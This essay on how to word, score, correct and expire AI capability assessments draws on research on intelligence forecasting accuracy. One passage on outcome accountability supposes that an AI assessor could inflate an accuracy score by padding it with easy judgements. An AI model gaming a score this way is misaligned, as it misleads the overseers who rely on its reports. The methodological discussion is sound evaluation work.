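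When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that would require them. A headline saying that Claude could help people make such weapons would have gone beyond this statement, and so would a claim that the safeguards were unnecessary.

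Acting on such a weak claim can still be sensible. If a safeguard costs c and would prevent a harm of size H, it is worth having when the probability p that the model has the dangerous capability satisfies

p > c / H

If the harm is 50 times the cost of a precaution, a probability above 2 per cent is enough to justify taking it. But a 2 per cent chance does not justify telling the public that the model has the capability.

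The phrase can also hide poor testing. A developer may use it after running two easy tests that cannot rule out much, or after testing thoroughly and finding a model close to the threshold. Reed and colleagues note that a natural point for ruling out a risk can be when a model scores below human experts. When they added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on three others, so those tests could not rule out the risk.

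Developers could prevent most misreadings of their assessments by adding a probability and naming the test that failed to settle the question. When METR assessed whether Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 had crossed a threshold for speeding up research, it used the word "plausible", which also needs a number to prevent misreading.

### An illustration

The example assessment below applies these rules to the question of how much AI research current systems can do unaided. Its percentages are judgements that another assessor could reasonably set higher or lower.

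| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Question and date | How much AI research can the best current systems do unaided? Evidence up to November 2026. "Unaided" means that a person sets the question and gives no more help until the system submits a result. |
| Bottom line | Current systems can do much of the work in an AI research project, but they are very unlikely to be able to complete a substantial, open-ended one unaided. |
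| Key judgement 1, with likelihood | It is very unlikely (about 10 per cent) that any current system could produce a result that experts would accept in at least half of such projects. |
| Confidence in judgement 1 | Moderate. Experts rejected both results in the one direct test, and no developer claims this ability. But the test covered only two projects. |
| Key judgement 2, with likelihood | It is likely (about 70 per cent) that the best systems can complete most well-defined research tasks of a few days if a person directs them. |
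| Confidence in judgement 2 | Low. The main evidence is OpenAI's own measurement, which nobody outside the company has reproduced. |
| Sources and limits | Kirgis and colleagues ran the direct test, on models that developers have since improved. METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI chose which of their own results to publish. |
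| Main assumption | No developer has a much stronger system that it has kept secret. If one does, judgement 1 may be wrong. |
| Rival readings | The agents may have failed because of a poor harness (about 20 per cent), or the judges may have been too harsh on rival answers to their own questions (about 15 per cent). A better harness and judges who do not know which results came from AI would test these explanations. |
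| Dissent | No second assessor has reviewed these judgements. METR's view that some models may have crossed Anthropic's research threshold does not contradict judgement 1, because that threshold concerns the speed of research and not autonomy. |
| What would change the verdict | If such judges accepted at least 5 of 10 unaided projects, the likelihood in judgement 1 would rise to at least 50 per cent. If directed agents failed most tasks of a few days in an independent test, the likelihood in judgement 2 would fall below 30 per cent. |
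| Next review | February 2027, or on the release of a much stronger model. |

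## How can an institution tell whether its assessments are any good?

An institution can judge its assessors by how they work, which psychologists call process accountability, or by whether they turn out to be right, which psychologists call outcome accountability. To judge process, a manager checks whether an analyst described the sources, considered other explanations and kept assumptions apart from evidence. To judge outcomes, the manager waits and counts how many judgements were correct. US intelligence agencies rely mostly on process accountability. In *The Limits of Prediction* (2019), a personal view, CIA analyst Bobby W. explains that agencies promote people for mastering accepted analytic practices rather than for forecasting correctly, and wants agencies to reward both.

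Process accountability rewards care and protects analysts from bad luck, since a sound 80 per cent forecast fails one time in five. But Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that it can become a ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. Outcome accountability rewards accuracy, leaves analysts free to use methods that no guideline mentions, and vindicates a dissenter who was right. But it is easy to game. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, they produced the rise by shifting the dates of shipments and paying early for services. An AI assessor could similarly improve an accuracy score by adding easy judgements, such as that a new model can summarise a news article.

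Blaming analysts after a failure is a crude form of outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that it mainly changes which mistakes analysts make. Suppose dangerous models average 1.5 on a test and harmless ones average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An assessor who flags every model above 0.75 catches 77 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 23 per cent of the harmless ones. After a scandal over a missed danger, she lowers the threshold to 0, which catches 93 per cent of the dangerous models but also flags half of the harmless ones. She is no better at distinguishing the two groups, and the next scandal will probably be about false alarms.

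Tetlock and Mellers propose comparing managers' ratings of how analysts work with the accuracy of those analysts' later conclusions, to test whether good procedure produces accurate judgements. If the agencies' official theory of good analysis is right, analysts with higher ratings should also be more accurate.

Some experts think accuracy is the wrong target. *Forecasting and Anticipatory Thinking* (2018), a National Academies workshop report, includes psychologist Gary Klein's argument that a forecast must also be useful and that strict procedures suppress insight. His example is an analyst who told superiors that Germany could reunify. The agency published the analyst's paper with so many caveats that the thesis was hard to recognise. But if the agency had recorded the analyst's own probability before editing began, the analyst would have received credit when Germany did reunify, so the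 example supports scoring forecasts at least as much as it counts against it.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

The most detailed evidence comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in the internal version of their reports, and two experts from outside their division established what had happened.

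The forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which the researchers broke into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The first number is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event a probability equal to how often the events happened overall. The second is the improvement from giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. The third is the penalty for imperfect calibration.

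Most of that penalty came from underconfidence, meaning the analysts' probabilities were too close to 50 per cent. The bias was stronger on difficult and important questions, perhaps because analysts are more cautious when a mistake would have serious consequences. On average, their probabilities differed from how often the events occurred by about 13 percentage points. Making the probabilities more extreme afterwards, for example by turning 75 per cent into 90, cut the gap to about 5 points. The same adjustment turned 90 per cent into 100, which an AI assessor should avoid because it leaves no room for error. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations not to copy the adjustment before studying their own forecasts.

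In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Barnes later tested whether the topics had simply been easy, using 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. They found no support for this explanation, and the analysts were again well calibrated but underconfident.

The 2014 study's omissions are a more serious limit for AI assessment. The researchers scored only 39 per cent of the 3,881 judgements in the reports. They left out explanations, such as why an event had happened, which made up a quarter of the total, and conditional forecasts, which made up 15 per cent. They also left out judgements with no number or no clear outcome. "The model failed because it lacks the ability" is an explanation, so the Canadian analysts' good record doesn't show how often such judgements are right.

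US agencies have no comparable record. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies do not systematically assess their estimates, so nobody can tell whether their famous failures are typical. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many in the agencies resist measurement and prefer critical review.

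The agencies have an internal prediction market, where analysts bet points on future events and the price serves as a probability. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with the agencies' reports on 99 questions. The reports gave no numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to the truth.

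Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* and found that the readers' estimates depended partly on their own beliefs. Before reading the reports, the five readers had made their own forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.194. The market's score of 0.188 was not significantly better. The probabilities the readers inferred from the reports scored 0.252. The comparison may therefore have measured how well five people can guess what a vague report means.

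In another comparison, by Goldstein and colleagues, the market had an error score of 0.23 and the best method for combining outside volunteers' forecasts scored 0.15, about 35 per cent lower. The method could explain some of the gap, because a formula combined the volunteers' forecasts, whereas trading combined the analysts'. The volunteers also came from a pool of thousands, of whom only a fraction were superforecasters, as Oliver objected in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The result therefore doesn't directly test the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence officers with access to secret information by 30 per cent.

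At the workshop where Klein spoke, Barbara Mellers complained that the agencies still lacked the feedback that drives progress. Without a measure of accuracy, she argued, they cannot tell whether a new tool or training course helps. She compared such a measure to the micrometer, which let steam engine developers see whether a small design change had helped. The obstacle may be more political than technical. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo that advocates crowd forecasting, blames internal politics for much of the failure to bring forecasting training and probabilities into intelligence analysis.

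### Checking a judgement that has no date

An election forecast can be scored after the vote, but a claim such as "This model can take over a small company's network" has no set date for scoring, so an assessor has to choose one. The wording must first pass what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer the question without asking what it meant. Stastny and Lehner give the example of a fictional report that warned of "widespread internal violence", which they turned into a question about whether fighting between two groups would kill at least 100 people within a week. An AI assessor could similarly ask whether the model will complete a particular simulated attack in at least 5 of 20 runs before 1 June. Both questions lose some of the original meaning, since a country can be violent without meeting the threshold and a model can be dangerous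 without passing that test.

Capability judgements can be easier to check than forecasts of harm. If a government acts on a warning, the harm may never happen, and a sound forecast will look wrong. But testers can still run the model without its safeguards and find out whether it had the ability in question.

Assessors can make a judgement checkable by attaching a forecast of the model's score on a held-out test. They might give an 80 per cent chance that the model will score between 60 and 75 per cent on tasks they have not seen. Another body then runs the test. Over many such forecasts, about 80 per cent of the scores should fall inside the stated ranges. A good record would show that the assessors can predict test results, though the tests might still be poor measures of the ability being assessed.

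The institution could also record the best result anyone obtains with the same model over the next six months. If the assessor's score was 40 per cent and another team reaches 63, the 23-point difference measures how much performance the assessor failed to elicit. Such differences can be large, as they were when AISI raised the token budget in its cyber tests.

The best result is partly luck, however. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60 per cent, and 20 teams each test it on 50 tasks of their own. The highest score will average about 73 per cent, even if their set-ups are equally good. The institution should therefore rerun the winning set-up on new tasks before treating the difference as an error. It should also note whether the winning method existed at the time of the assessment, because if it did, the assessor missed something. A small difference is reassuring only if others tried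 hard to improve on the assessor's result.

A blind repeat tests whether the verdict depends on who makes it. A second body gets the same question and the same access to the model, but does not see the first body's conclusion until it has written its own. The joint US and UK assessment of Kimi K3 was not a blind repeat, because the two institutes worked together. Some agreement will occur by chance. If both bodies conclude "can" 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on 68 per cent of cases even if their verdicts are unrelated (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). They may also agree because they make the same mistake. Repeating every assessment would be expensive, but an institution could repeat a random sample.

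Finally, the institution should log every revision, with the date, the old and new probabilities and the reason. The administrators of the agencies' prediction market recorded the probability on each question daily, so researchers could later look up the market's forecast on a given day.

| Method | What it checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a held-out score | Whether assessors can predict the system's results | Forecasting scores is established; attaching a forecast to each capability judgement is an inference from it |
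| Best result within six months | Missed elicitation | Inference |
| Blind repeat by a second body | Whether the verdict depends on the assessor | Established in research; its routine use for AI assessments is an inference |
| Log of revisions | How often verdicts change, and why | Established in forecasting; ICD 203 also requires analysts to explain changes |

These records would also allow the comparison that Tetlock and Mellers proposed. An institution could score each assessment against a reporting checklist such as STREAM, then see whether the highest-scoring assessments had left less of the system's capability unelicited.

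### What twenty judgements can prove

Suppose an institution makes 20 judgements in a year that it calls "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent under ICD 203. By the end of the year, checks have confirmed 14 of them, or 70 per cent, which is well inside the range.

That record proves little. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 46 to 88 per cent, so the right term might have been "roughly even chance" or "very likely". A worse record would not prove much either. If the true rate were 55 per cent, which still counts as "likely", there would be about a 13 per cent chance that 8 or fewer of the 20 were borne out.

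The institution would need about 80 judgements, or four years' work, to estimate a rate of around 70 per cent to within 10 points either way, and over 320 to estimate it to within 5 points. It would need even more if the judgements were not independent, for example because they all relied on the same harness.

This is also an argument against paying assessors by results. Tetlock and Mellers describe a simple model of pay:

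w = s + b(a + e)

Here w is the analyst's pay, s a fixed salary, b the bonus rate, a the analyst's effort and e luck. When e is large, a bonus mostly adds risk to the analyst's income. An institution with only 20 judgements a year would do better to use the results for training and pool them over several years.

### Correcting and grading in public

In March 2026 METR corrected its time-horizon estimates, cutting the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Nothing about the models had changed. If horizons double every 4.5 months, a 20 per cent cut moves a forecast milestone back by about six weeks, since

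4.5 × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.4 months.

This is much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates for the strongest models, but the correction matters to anyone who used the old figures. An assessment that quoted a horizon from January would have been out of date by April, even if it contained no mistakes of its own. Assessors should therefore list the outside measurements that each judgement depends on, so that they can find and revise the affected judgements when a source issues a correction. Some readers may trust an institution less after it admits an error, but an institution that never publishes corrections is probably not checking its work.

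The AI Futures Project has graded its own 2025 predictions and published the results. Readers can therefore consider its record before relying on its next forecast, which they cannot do with most organisations that write about the future of AI. The weakness of self-grading is that forecasters have an interest in how ambiguous cases are resolved, and there may be many such cases. In the Canadian study, about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, although the analysts had tried to be specific. Mandel and Barnes had people from outside the analysts' division decide the outcomes. As a check, both coders scored the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 per cent. An organisation grading itself could do the same and publish the cases it could not resolve.

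### When should an assessment expire?

No standard sets an expiry date for AI capability assessments, so the rules suggested here are inferences from how quickly the evidence changes.

An assessment of "the best current systems" goes out of date fastest. If an assessor can tolerate an error of a factor k in the time horizon, and the horizon doubles every D months, the assessment lasts for

D × log₂ k

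months. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, an assessor who can accept being wrong by a factor of two has 4.5 months. One who can accept only a factor of 1.5 has about 2.6. After a year without revision, the assessment would understate the horizon by a factor of about six.

An assessment of one model can last longer. If the model has genuinely completed a task, it can still do so next year, provided its developer has not changed it and the same tools are available. A finding that it cannot do the task is less durable, because a better harness or a fall in prices can overturn it. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy twice as many, and on AISI's cyber tasks every doubling of tokens raised the score.

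| Judgement | Review it after | Review it sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| This model can do the task | 12 months | The developer changes the model, or somebody finds a fault in the test |
| This model cannot do the task | 3 months | A new harness beats the recorded score, the price halves, or the developer trains the model further |
| The best current systems can or cannot do the task | 3 months | A developer releases a much stronger model |

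The periods in the table are rough, and an institution could adjust them using its own log. If it reviews its "cannot" judgements after three months and has to reverse a third of them, it should review them sooner. If it rarely reverses one, even though others have seriously tried to improve on its results, it can wait longer.

An expired assessment is still evidence of what the system could do on the date of the test. But a regulator should not treat it as current, particularly if it concluded that the system could not do something and the model's weights are public. If a later test reveals a danger, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so its assessors should keep reviewing it for as long as people use it.
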